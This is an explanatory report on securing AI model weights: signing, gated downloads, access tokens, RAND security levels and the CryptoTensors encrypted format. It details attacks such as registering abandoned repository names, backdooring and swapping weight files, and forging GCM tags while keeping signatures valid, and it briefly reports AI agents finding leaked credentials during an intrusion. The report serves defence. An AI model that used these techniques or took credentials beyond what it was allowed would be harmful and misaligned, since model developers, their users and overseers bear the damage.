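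An attack of this kind has already happened with ordinary software. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had put a backdoor into SolarWinds' network-management software. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that the compromised software escaped notice for months partly because it had a valid signature. The coalition mentions SolarWinds as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but the intruders didn't need to steal a key. They altered the software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result. An AI developer can reduce this risk by signing the model as soon as training ends and checking that signature before publication, though that won't help if the training data was poisoned.

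Pearcy recommends scanning models for malicious code as well as signing them. The scan examines a file's contents, and the signature confirms that the file a company later deploys is the one it scanned. However, scanners are better at finding malicious code in a file than a backdoor in the weights.

A thief who steals a signing key can sign any model as the developer. The theft also casts doubt on the developer's older signatures, because a plain signature doesn't reliably prove when it was made. The developer then has to sign every model again and tell users to reject the old key. Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, and its log shows which signatures came before a break-in. However, an attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign models until someone notices.

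Sharif's draft would limit the damage by using several levels of keys. A root key would stay in secure hardware for years and approve the keys that sign models, which the developer would replace every few months. But these keys use elliptic-curve cryptography, as do those in the OMS documentation's examples. It is one of the older public-key methods that the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 might affect. Someone who learned to forge such signatures could impersonate any developer who uses them, without stealing a key.

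### Abandoned account names

Many programs fetch a model by its account and repository names. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name. The new owner could then upload a different model at the old address, and programs still using that address would download it.

Users sometimes get no warning that a model's files now come from someone else. If a developer deletes an account, its models disappear, and programs that need them stop working. But if the developer first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working. If someone else then registers the old account name, the redirect stops and programs receive the newcomer's files instead.

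Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose original owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the environments where the models ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names that were free to register. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

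A signature stops this attack if the identity behind it is separate from the account name. Someone who registered an abandoned NVIDIA account would still lack NVIDIA's private key. If the account name is the identity, as in the Kaggle experiment, the new owner might be able to produce valid signatures under the old name. A host that issues identities should therefore never reassign a deleted name. Without signatures, users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of the model, which the new owner's repository won't contain, or by keeping their own copy.

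### What to do with unsigned models

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, October 16, 2026) announced Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by first using signatures to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, and then testing what the model does.

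The guidance advises companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. It doesn't tell them to reject every unsigned model, which would rule out much of what is available. It also recommends that, after deploying a model, companies watch for changes to the repositories that distribute it.

For an unsigned model, a company can at least test where the weights came from. Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that compares two models and estimates whether they share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* explains that the tool first compares the models' designs. If that doesn't settle the question, it compares the weights in five ways. One compares the values in corresponding layers, which show almost no correlation in independently trained models. Another compares the relationships between the numbers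 that represent different words, a pattern that survives further training. The tool can also search for a model's likely ancestors in a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related, and it classified 107 (96.4%) correctly. The published error rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantised versions but had trouble with drastic changes, such as training a much smaller model to imitate the original.

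This makes the tool useful for checking a claim such as "this is a quantised version of Llama", but much less useful for finding tampering. A backdoored copy of Qwen is still descended from Qwen, and the better an attacker preserves the original weights, the more convincing the match will be.

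## How does a model host decide who may download the weights?

A publisher that wants to choose who can use its model can restrict the repository, since signatures and digests don't prevent unauthorized downloads. The model host then checks each person's account before sending any weights. Hugging Face calls these models "gated". According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, publishers often use gating to share early research models before a wider release.

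### From login to download

Suppose a university researcher wants to download a gated model. She first logs in to her Hugging Face account. This is fairly weak authentication, since it shows only that she controls the account, and anyone with an email address can open one. She then requests access on the model's page, where she must agree to share her username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can add other questions, such as who employs her, but the host doesn't check her answers.

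By default, Hugging Face automatically approves every request for access to a gated model, so anyone with an account can download the weights and the publisher mainly gets a list of names. A publisher that wants to be selective can switch to manual approval, which lets it accept or reject each request and withdraw access later. A rejected user can't ask again, although the same person could presumably try from a second account. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations.

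Her programs can't fill in a login page, so they identify themselves with an access token, a long string of characters that the host issues to her account. She can create one in her settings or let Hugging Face's command-line tool obtain one. The tool prints a short code, which she enters in her browser to approve the request. The tool then saves a token on her disk. This token expires, but the tool renews it automatically as long as she keeps using it. Anyone who copies a working token can use it as if they were her.

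Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* describes a download process that uses two tokens. The user's program sends the first to the Hugging Face Hub, along with the name of the repository and the revision. The Hub returns error 401 if authentication fails because the token is missing or invalid, and error 403 if authorisation fails because the user lacks permission. Otherwise, it issues a second, time-limited token that works only for that repository and revision. The program sends this token to a separate storage service, which delivers the files.

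### What a thief gets from a stolen token

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token that users can create. A read token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including the private repositories of any organisation the owner belongs to. A write token also allows changes to any repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions that the owner selects. All three work until someone revokes them.

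In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced short-lived tokens for automated jobs, which it announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Many developers publish models with a script that runs on a service such as GitHub, and previously they had to store a token there. A developer can now tell Hugging Face in advance which GitHub repository, branch and script may publish to the model's page. When the script runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of where the job came from. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature (authentication), confirms that the details exactly match the developer's list (authorisation), and returns a token that lasts an hour. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* also describes a read-only version for jobs that download gated models.

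| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Read token | Download every private or gated model its owner can read | Until someone revokes it |
| Write token | Also replace files wherever its owner may write | Until someone revokes it |
| Fine-grained token for reading one model | Download that model | Until someone revokes it |
| One-hour token for publishing | Replace files in one repository | An hour at most |
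| One-hour token for downloading | Download every gated model its owner has access to, but no private ones | An hour at most |
| Storage token | Download one revision of one repository, or upload to it if the token allows writing | Until its stated expiry time |

A token that lasts an hour gives a thief enough time to download a model. The 140-gigabyte example model takes about 19 minutes to download over a connection of one gigabit per second. For secrecy, the number of models a token gives access to therefore matters more than how soon it expires.

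A short token lifetime is more useful against tampering, because a thief who finds an old publishing token in a log file can't use it. But a thief who acts within the hour can replace the weights, and the altered files stay on the host after the token expires. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, uses the same system and warns that a weakness in the publishing script can be as bad as a stolen credential. An attacker who can edit the script doesn't need to steal a token, since the script requests a new one each time it runs. If the same script signs the model through Sigstore, the attacker's version will carry a valid signature.

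Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so that the owner can revoke one without disturbing the others. For live services, it recommends using only fine-grained tokens. If a company wants to use a gated model, Hugging Face suggests that one employee request access, create a fine-grained token for that model, and put the token into the company's application. This is much safer than using the employee's read token, but the publisher has approved only one person, while everyone with access to the application's settings can download the weights.

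Organisations on Hugging Face's paid plans can restrict the tokens that can access their repositories. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* says that all kinds of token work by default, but an organisation can accept only fine-grained tokens or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token. Administrators' own tokens need no approval, so someone who takes over an administrator's account could create a token without anyone else's approval.

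### How tokens leak

Programmers often leave tokens in code they publish. In December 2023 the security company Lasso Security reported finding 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of these, 655 had write permission, and some allowed changes to the repositories that held Meta's Llama 2. Anyone who had found those tokens first could have replaced the weights that other people downloaded.

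Hugging Face access tokens still leak into code. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, reports 114 occurrences per million commits, or about one in every 8,800, on its reference page *Hugging Face user access token*. The rate counts every appearance, so it may include the same token several times and tokens that no longer work.

Anyone who finds another person's token can now send it to Hugging Face, which cancels it immediately and emails the owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so an attacker can't use the reply to test guesses. An organisation's administrator can only block a member's token from accessing that organisation, and the token keeps working everywhere else.

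Tokens can also leak from the host. In late May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running demonstrations of AI applications. Developers store "secrets" there for their applications to use, such as access tokens and passwords for other services. The company said it suspected an intruder had reached some of these secrets. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, it revoked a number of the tokens, emailed their owners and advised everyone else to replace theirs. The disclosure doesn't state how many users the breach affected or when the access began, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* also described the number as unconfirmed. Revoking a token prevents further downloads but can't recover anything the thief has already taken.

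Hugging Face also removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, because it is hard to trace who used one. It said it planned to retire the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. Its documentation still lists the read and write tokens.

Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a flaw that leaked access tokens from Gradio, Hugging Face's software for building web demonstrations of models. If a developer added a Hugging Face login button to a Gradio application and ran it outside Hugging Face Spaces, the application created a mock login page, apparently for testing. Anyone who opened that page received a cookie containing the server owner's real token, which was trivial to decode. Version 6.6.0 fixed this. The damage would have depended on the token's permissions. A fine-grained token might have given the visitor access to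 a single model, while a write token might have let them alter everything the owner had published.

During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents likewise found working credentials in a public dataset, and Hugging Face again advised its users to replace their tokens.

### The LLaMA leak

Even if nobody steals a token, an approved user can pass on the files. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use and decided on each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on 4chan that let anybody download them. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the files with each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites, but copies continued to spread.

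Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak, but it was probably someone Meta had approved or someone who got the files from an approved user. Nothing suggests that the permission check malfunctioned. In their RAND study, Nevo and colleagues cite the case as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. They say there was arguably a second such leak in 2024, when a customer's employee leaked Mistral's Miqu model. Meta later released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it.

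Careful selection of users helps less as their number grows. If each of n holders has the same chance p of leaking the model in a year, and the holders are independent of one another, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five holders, 39% with 50, and more than 99% with 500. Real holders differ in how likely they are to leak, and a publisher can't measure that likelihood, but one leak is enough to make the model public. After that, as Nevo and colleagues point out, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

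Hugging Face checks a user's permission when they download the weights, and the publisher has no control over the downloaded copy. Exoscale, a European cloud company that runs models for its customers, needs a customer's Hugging Face token to import a gated model, but then uses its own stored copy. The model would keep running even if the publisher later withdrew the customer's access.

A service can repeat the access check by downloading the weights each time it starts. Some of the ready-made software packages that Hugging Face offers for Dell servers contain no weights and download them at launch, using a token the customer supplies. Withdrawing access would then stop the next launch, provided no copy of the weights remained on the server. The customer could still save the files while they were there, so this arrangement mainly works for customers who follow the rules.

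Gating still lets the publisher see who downloaded the model and contact them about dangerous flaws. Each user has also agreed to the terms, which may help in a lawsuit. These benefits are of little use to a developer who wants to keep the model secret.

### RAND's Security Level 3

A developer also has to control access to its own copies, which employees may be able to reach without going through a download page. In 2024 the RAND study proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading "cyber-capable institutions", which are mainly the intelligence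 services of powerful states. Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the very best of these institutions.

On August 25, 2026, RAND turned the third level into a detailed standard, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, with 262 controls against 31 types of attack that it considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months. It adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures for US government computer systems, which many security teams already know.

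NIST's catalogue calls for a system to identify each user uniquely and to require more than a password from anyone with special privileges. A token shared by several employees would fail the first requirement, because the records would show which token opened the weights but not who used it. A separate RAND guide recommends encrypting the weights and basing access on a person's role. The 2024 study also recommended that companies reduce the number of people with access, which lowers n in the formula above.

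The catalogue also includes "dual authorization", which requires two people to approve certain actions and is aimed at insiders. One dishonest engineer, or a thief with one engineer's password, can't copy the weights alone, although two colluding engineers can. The catalogue suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person approval for access to its weights. On a gated Hugging Face page, by contrast, one person at the publisher can approve a request, and under the default settings no approval is needed.

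To limit copying, RAND (2024) recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and hardening the interfaces people use to access them. Most staff who work with a model need only to query it or run experiments on it, and they can do both through software without receiving the weights file. RAND places such copy-resistant interfaces at Level 3.

A developer can also cap the speed at which data leaves those systems, as Anthropic has begun to do. The time a thief needs is the size of the model divided by the permitted rate:

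| Permitted rate | Time to copy 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second (one gigabit) | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 39 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 162 days |

Text is so compact that a slow connection can carry many of a model's answers. A large service might still need more than the lowest rate here, and a thief could hide the weights in what looks like ordinary output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's output for such hidden data, to make a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. It presents this as a step from Level 3 towards Level 4.

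RAND's 2024 study based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for leading AI companies, and on published accounts of real attacks. Its estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. For example, RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates seem a reasonable basis for deciding what to fix first, but they don't measure how often a company at Level 3 would keep a criminal gang out.

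RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special Level 5 buildings to stop a determined intelligence service, which Level 3 isn't meant to do. The buildings would have one-way data links, software that doesn't change and tight limits on who may enter. RAND says developers could build them with existing technology, but the restrictions make them unsuitable for most commercial services. It recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

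Level 3 is also hard to apply when customers receive their own copies of the weights. A cap of one megabyte a second suits a server that only answers questions, but it is impractical for a model host, which has to deliver whole copies quickly. A developer could require every licensed customer to meet the standard, but a hospital or a small software company is unlikely to put 262 controls in place for one model, and the weights would still be easiest to steal from the least careful customer.

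## How can a model file be copied by anyone but opened only with a key?

A model host can control who downloads a file, but not who copies it afterward. If the developer encrypts the weights before publishing them, anyone can copy the file but only someone with the key can open it, so the developer only has to control who gets the key. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a file format that works this way. It extends Safetensors, the format many developers use to publish weights, so that existing software could load the encrypted files with little change.

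### The Safetensors layout

Older weight files such as `pytorch_model.bin` can contain code that runs when someone loads them. Hugging Face designed Safetensors to hold nothing but data. The documentation for CryptoTensors 0.2, free software that implements the encrypted format, describes the layout that the two formats share:

- The first eight bytes give the length of the header.
- The header is a piece of text that lists the model's tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix, and a language model typically has several hundred. For each one, the header gives its name, its number type, its shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends.
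- The rest of the file is the data, one tensor after another.

For example, a tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 that uses two-byte numbers takes up 8,192 bytes. If it comes first, the header gives its start and end positions as 0 and 8,192. The header also has a free-text section called `__metadata__`, where CryptoTensors puts its additions.

Because the header gives every tensor's position, a program can fetch one tensor without reading the others (lazy loading). It can also map the file into memory and use the bytes without copying them. Encrypting the whole file as one block would rule out both, since the program would have to decrypt everything before it could read even the header. It would also be impossible for the 140-gigabyte example model, because AES-GCM, the authenticated encryption that Zhu and colleagues tested, can handle only about 69 gigabytes in one operation.

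### A separate key for each tensor

Zhu and colleagues leave the header readable and encrypt the tensors. The saving software encrypts each tensor with its own randomly generated data key. It then encrypts each data key with a master key, a step known as wrapping, and stores the wrapped key in the header. Anyone with the master key can unwrap the data keys and decrypt the whole model.

Giving each tensor its own key, instead of encrypting them all directly with the master key, protects against repeated initialisation vectors. An initialisation vector is a number that AES-GCM needs for each encryption and must never reuse with the same key. If software does reuse one, an outsider can combine the two encrypted tensors to cancel out the encryption and learn how their contents differ. With separate keys, two tensors can safely have the same initialisation vector.

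Wrapping also means that changing the master key takes little computation. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the tests, has 707 tensors, so its data keys come to about 23 kilobytes. CryptoTensors 0.2.3 can rewrap those keys under a new master key without re-encrypting the model's 66 gigabytes of weights. A developer could use this to give each customer a different master key.

However, rewrapping doesn't lock out anyone who had the old master key. They can unwrap the data keys from an old copy of the header, and those data keys still open the weights in the new file. To lock them out, the developer has to generate new data keys and encrypt the weights again, which protects only the new files.

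The header gains four fields:

- `__crypto_keys__` identifies the master key and the signing key and can say where to find them. In CryptoTensors 0.2.3 it holds each key's type, algorithm, identifier and address, but never the key itself.
- `__encryption__` holds each tensor's wrapped data key, together with the initialisation vectors and tags needed for decryption.
- `__policy__` holds rules about when the model may run, in an access-rule language called Rego. One set is for the loading software and another is for a key broker.
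- `__signature__` holds the developer's signature on the rest of the header.

These fields add about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for Qwen3-32B.

A model host can still index the file, because the header stays readable. So can a competitor, who learns the name and shape of every weight matrix and can probably recognise which open-weight model the developer started from. (One line of the CryptoTensors documentation has the master key encrypting the entire header, but the code doesn't do this.)

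### Saving and loading

To save a model, the developer chooses the algorithms and supplies the master key, a signing key pair, a list of tensors to encrypt and the access rules. The software encrypts the listed tensors and wraps their keys. It then assembles the header, signs it, adds the signature and writes the file. The encrypted data is as long as the original, so every tensor stays at the same position.

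Ordinary Safetensors software can therefore open the file without reporting an error, but it reads the encrypted bytes as weights, so the resulting model produces nonsense.

In Zhu and colleagues' design, software that understands the format loads the model in this order:

1. It reads the header and looks for the encryption fields. If it finds none, it treats the file as an ordinary Safetensors file.
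2. It fetches the public key that the header names and checks the signature on the header.
3. It evaluates the local access rules, for example by comparing the machine's identifier with a list.
4. It fetches the master key. If a key broker holds the key, the loader sends the broker the header and measurements of the machine. The broker checks the signature and its own set of rules before releasing the key.
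5. It unwraps the data keys and decrypts each tensor when the program first asks for it. If a tensor's tag doesn't match, decryption fails.

| Attempt | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A stranger downloads the file and tries to load it | Step 4, for lack of the master key |
| A licensed customer loads the model on a machine the rules exclude | Step 3 or step 4 |
| An intruder on the host edits the access rules, a tensor's name or its position | Step 2, because the signature no longer matches |
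| An intruder flips one bit of an encrypted tensor | Step 5, because the tag no longer matches |
| An intruder swaps the data of two encrypted tensors | Step 5, because each tensor has its own key |

The loader or the broker has to check the signature before applying the access rules because those rules come from the file. If it applied them first, an intruder could replace them with a rule that admits everyone.

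The released software, CryptoTensors 0.2.3, departs from this design by fetching the master key before it checks the signature and the rules. This makes little difference when the key is already on the customer's disk. When a remote service holds the key, the service releases it before the loader has checked anything, so the service's own checks have to be sound.

The service may also have less to check. When the library requests a key, it passes on only the key's identifier and address, as the code for CryptoTensors 0.2.3 shows. A company that wanted the broker to examine the header and the machine would need to add this in a plug-in. The loader also gives the local rules an empty input, so a rule about the machine's identity apparently has nothing to examine. Zhu and colleagues treated the broker as trusted and left its integration to future work, so their tests don't cover it. The next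 section covers how a broker can check a machine.

### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. They encrypted every tensor with AES-GCM, using 256-bit keys, and signed the headers with Ed25519, a common signature method. In one test they loaded the models into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server:

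| Model | Loading, ordinary file | Loading, encrypted file | Slowdown | Tokens per second, ordinary | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 6× | 197 | 194 |
| 1.7B | 0.5 s | 5.7 s | 10× | 198 | 195 |
| 4B | 1.1 s | 11.9 s | 11× | 126 | 127 |
| 8B | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 16× | 116 | 113 |
| 14B | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 20× | 78 | 79 |
| 32B | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 15× | 43 | 43 |

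The model generates tokens (pieces of text, often short words) at practically the same speed whether or not its file was encrypted, because the weights are already decrypted by then. Zhu and colleagues put the average loading slowdown at about 8 times, but their measurements range from 6 to 20 times and average 13.

Encryption increases the customer's total wait by a smaller proportion than it increases loading time. After loading the 32B model, vLLM took another 218 seconds to produce its first token, with or without encryption, so the total wait grew by a little under half, from about 226 seconds to 330. In the Transformers library, encryption increased the same model's loading time from 21 seconds to 108.

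The ordinary loading times are also suspiciously short. Zhu and colleagues kept the models on a 7,200-rpm hard disk, but loading the 66-gigabyte 32B model in 7.6 seconds requires more than eight gigabytes a second, far more than such a disk can read. They ran each benchmark 20 times on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, so the operating system had probably kept the files in memory after an earlier run. Loading the model from that disk for the first time would take over five minutes even without encryption, and encryption might add another third.

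Encryption added 104 seconds to the time needed to load 66 gigabytes. At that rate, the 140-gigabyte example model would take nearly four minutes longer to load. That delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but it is a significant drawback for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

### Why copying takes longer than decrypting

Decryption accounts for a small part of the delay. Zhu and colleagues timed each stage of loading one tensor of about 300 mebibytes (MiB, slightly more than a megabyte each) into PyTorch, the software most developers use to build and run models. The prototype took 0.41 seconds: 0.19 to copy the encrypted data into a new area of memory, 0.06 to decrypt it, and 0.17 to turn the result into a Python object, which involved another copy.

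That puts decryption at about 5.6 gigabytes a second. If nothing else slowed it down, decrypting the entire 32B model would take about 12 seconds.

An ordinary Safetensors file avoids most of the copying, because a program can use the bytes in the mapped file directly. If the bytes are encrypted, the program has to decrypt them into memory, which creates at least one new copy. The prototype made more than one, and memory use for the 300 MiB tensor peaked at nearly 900 MiB.

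The measured slowdown from encryption therefore depends on how much copying is involved in reading the ordinary file. When Zhu and colleagues read every tensor of the 32B model, the encrypted file took about 95 seconds both in PyTorch and in NumPy, a general library for numerical work. The ordinary file took 1.6 seconds in PyTorch but 41 seconds in NumPy, which makes its own copies. Reading the encrypted file was thus 61 times slower in PyTorch and 2.3 times slower in NumPy.

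Encryption also slows saving. Writing the 32B model from PyTorch took 150 seconds with encryption and 77 without. In a profile of a single tensor, copying accounted for 78% of the added time and encryption for 22%. The delay matters less for saving than for loading, because a developer saves the model once per release while customers load it at every restart.

The prototype's successor is CryptoTensors (2026), a free package last released on March 2, 2026. It removes some of the copying. By default, it divides each tensor into 2 MiB chunks, each with its own tag. On Linux and macOS, several processor cores can read different chunks straight into their final place in memory and decrypt them there. With Python 3.11 or later, PyTorch can then use that memory without copying it again. Each chunk's initialisation vector depends on its position, so rearranging the chunks causes an error. The example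 model would need about 67,000 tags, adding only about 1.4 megabytes to the headers. Nobody seems to have published timings for the new version.

### Replacing the file with an unprotected one

An intruder on the model host can't read the developer's encrypted file but can upload a different one. If the new file has no encryption fields, the loader accepts it in step 1 as an ordinary Safetensors file and never checks a signature.

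Suppose a hospital's supplier fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on confidential records and distributes the result in encrypted form. An intruder reads the unencrypted header to learn which model the supplier started from, downloads the public Qwen3-8B, adds a backdoor, and saves it unencrypted under the original file's name. The hospital's server starts without error, and faster than usual. The replacement was not trained on the confidential records, so its answers may be worse, but the staff would have to notice that and guess why.

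CryptoTensors 0.2.3 loads an unencrypted file even when the caller supplies decryption keys. The function that reads the header first checks for the `__encryption__` field and, if it is missing, reports the file as unencrypted without checking the keys. This is deliberate, because the package is meant to replace the ordinary Safetensors library and has to open both kinds of file. A customer who expects an encrypted model should therefore add a check that rejects any file without the field.

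### Which key checks the signature?

An intruder could also encrypt the replacement and sign it with their own key, so the loader must check the signature against the developer's key. In this format, the header specifies where to find that key.

The prototype's header can point to a local file, a web address or a key broker. In CryptoTensors 0.2.3, the loader passes the key's identifier and address to a series of "key providers", which search the user's registered keys, files on the disk, and an operating system setting. If the user has registered only the developer's key and the header specifies a different one, the search of registered keys correctly finds nothing.

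The file provider is riskier. A header can specify any key file on the machine by its full path, including one in the user's home folder. An intruder could put a key file in the same repository as the replacement model and write a header with the path where that key file is likely to be downloaded. Judging by the code, the loader would take both the master key and the public key from that file, and the replacement would pass every check. The intruder would have to guess the path correctly, and nobody has reported such an attack.

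The customer can prevent this by getting the developer's public key through a separate channel and giving it directly to the loader, which then ignores the location in the header. NVIDIA's customers have to do the same with the certificate for its model catalogue.

The library already takes this precaution with its own plug-ins. A company can supply a plug-in that fetches keys from its servers, and the library loads it only if its signature matches a public key written into the library's code. The code currently lists one public key, for a company platform called KoalaVault.

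### What the signed header doesn't cover

The developer's signature covers the header, which contains the tags of the encrypted tensors. Tensors that the developer leaves unencrypted have no tag. The signature covers their names, shapes and positions, but not their contents. The code in CryptoTensors 0.2.3 returns their data without checking it, so an intruder can rewrite those weights and every signature and tag will still match.

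The library encrypts every tensor by default, but Zhu and colleagues present partial encryption as a way to save time. In a test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random 10% of its 399 tensors made saving only about 5% slower. They suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. That would leave the remaining tensors open to tampering, and Pillar Security and Fujitsu had to change very few parameters to plant their backdoor.

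Partial encryption may not keep the model secret either. Zhu and colleagues measured time and memory use, but not what a thief could do with the unencrypted weights. If the developer had fine-tuned a public model, the thief could replace the encrypted weights with the public model's, and the result might work fairly well.

The format also protects only the weight files, so an intruder can alter the tokenizer or the configuration. Each of the thirty shards in the example model would have its own header and signature. If the developer used the same keys for two releases, an intruder could mix shards from both, and each shard would pass its own signature check.

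Customers who hold the master key can exploit a subtler weakness. They can unwrap the data keys, so they can compute valid tags for altered data. At first sight the signed header prevents this, because a new tag would break the signature. But a key holder can alter the data so that the tag stays the same. For data that fills m blocks of 16 bytes, AES-GCM computes

tag = C₁·Hᵐ⁺¹ + C₂·Hᵐ + … + Cₘ·H² + L·H + S

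where C₁ to Cₘ are the encrypted blocks and L records the length. H and S are values that anyone with the data key and the header can work out. (The sums and products follow special rules for 128-bit values, under which adding the same value twice gives zero.) If a dishonest customer adds d to the first block, they can cancel the effect on the tag by adding d·Hᵐ⁻¹ to the last one.

The last block would then decrypt to eight more or less random weights. The customer could hide even that by spreading the correction over the lowest bits of a few hundred weights, where it would hardly affect the model. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know H.

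Nobody seems to have tried the attack on CryptoTensors, and the customer would also need a way to distribute the altered file. Still, the possibility of the attack means the signature can't fully establish who produced the weights, although Zhu and colleagues say it establishes trust in the file's origin. Adding a SHA-256 digest of each tensor's encrypted data to the signed header would fix the problem, because the key doesn't help anyone create altered data that matches the digest.

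A developer can get the same protection today by signing the finished, encrypted files with OpenSSF Model Signing. The manifest would also cover the tokenizer and configuration, and checking it would reveal whether someone had replaced a file with an unprotected one. A model host or an auditor could verify the signature without the master key. The customer's server would have to read all the files again to check them.

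### A customer with the key can keep the model

Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect against an adversary who has the file but not the keys. A licensed customer has both, so once the loader has decrypted the tensors, they sit unencrypted in the customer's memory, and the same library can write them back to disk. Its save function encrypts only if the caller supplies an encryption configuration. By leaving that out, a customer can convert the model in two commands to a normal Safetensors file, which works anywhere without a key.

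The customer can bypass the header's local access rules by deleting the check, since it runs in open-source software on their own machine. A key broker's rules are harder to avoid because the broker can refuse to send the key. But once the broker sends it to a machine the customer fully controls, nothing in the file limits what the customer does with the model.

A customer could also leak the master key instead of the weights. The key is short enough to send in a text message, and it would open every copy of the file that uses it, including copies strangers had saved from a public host. If downloads were access-controlled, most strangers would never have had the file.

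CryptoTensors would therefore not have stopped a customer's employee from leaking Mistral's Miqu model. It would help protect the weights if a customer's backup disk went missing or a burglar copied the files from a server that fetched its key from elsewhere. If the customer might misuse the model, the developer needs a machine that can use the key without letting its operator read the decrypted weights. Later sections cover such machines.

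### Other encrypted formats

Developers could encrypt models before CryptoTensors, but mostly within one company's software. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can both run encrypted models, but Zhu and colleagues note that each works only with particular file formats and depends closely on its own software for running the model.

Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, is closer to the design of CryptoTensors. It also encrypts the weights in chunks and can decrypt them without enlarging the file. According to its documentation, however, it doesn't encrypt or authenticate the tensors' names, types or shapes, and it provides only minimal authentication, such as confirming that the user entered the right passphrase. Someone who could edit the file could presumably swap the labels of two tensors of the same shape, which the signature on the header prevents in CryptoTensors.

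A few newer tools build on the idea, including KoalaVault's *Koava*, which uses a single command to convert Safetensors files to the CryptoTensors format, upload them to KoalaVault's platform and publish them on Hugging Face. KoalaVault is trying to offer the format as a service, but the tool's existence doesn't show how many developers use it.

IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that writes internet standards, describes an encrypted format for files of any kind. It encrypts the whole file with one content key and wraps that key separately for each recipient, so fifty customers could download the same 140 gigabytes and each open it with their own key. CryptoTensors has room for only one wrapped copy of each data key, so every customer with a different master key needs a different header. SAFE can also require two credentials from the same recipient, such as a passphrase and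 a private key, so a thief who steals only one can't open the file. The draft was due to expire in September 2026.

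## How can a key be released only to an approved machine?

To stop a customer from keeping the decrypted weights, the developer can have a key broker send the key only to a machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that hides the weights from the machine's operator. Attestation gives the broker evidence that the TEE is real and runs the right software.

### How a TEE keeps the operator out

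Data centres usually run software in virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual ones, and it can ordinarily read the memory of all of them. Two features of recent server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted bytes.

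The weights must also be protected on the GPUs, the chips that do most of a large model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin as GPU generations with a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory. Red Hat (2026) explains that hardware encrypts transfers from the processor to the GPU with AES-GCM, the authenticated encryption that CryptoTensors also uses, and that only the processor's and GPU's TEEs have the keys.

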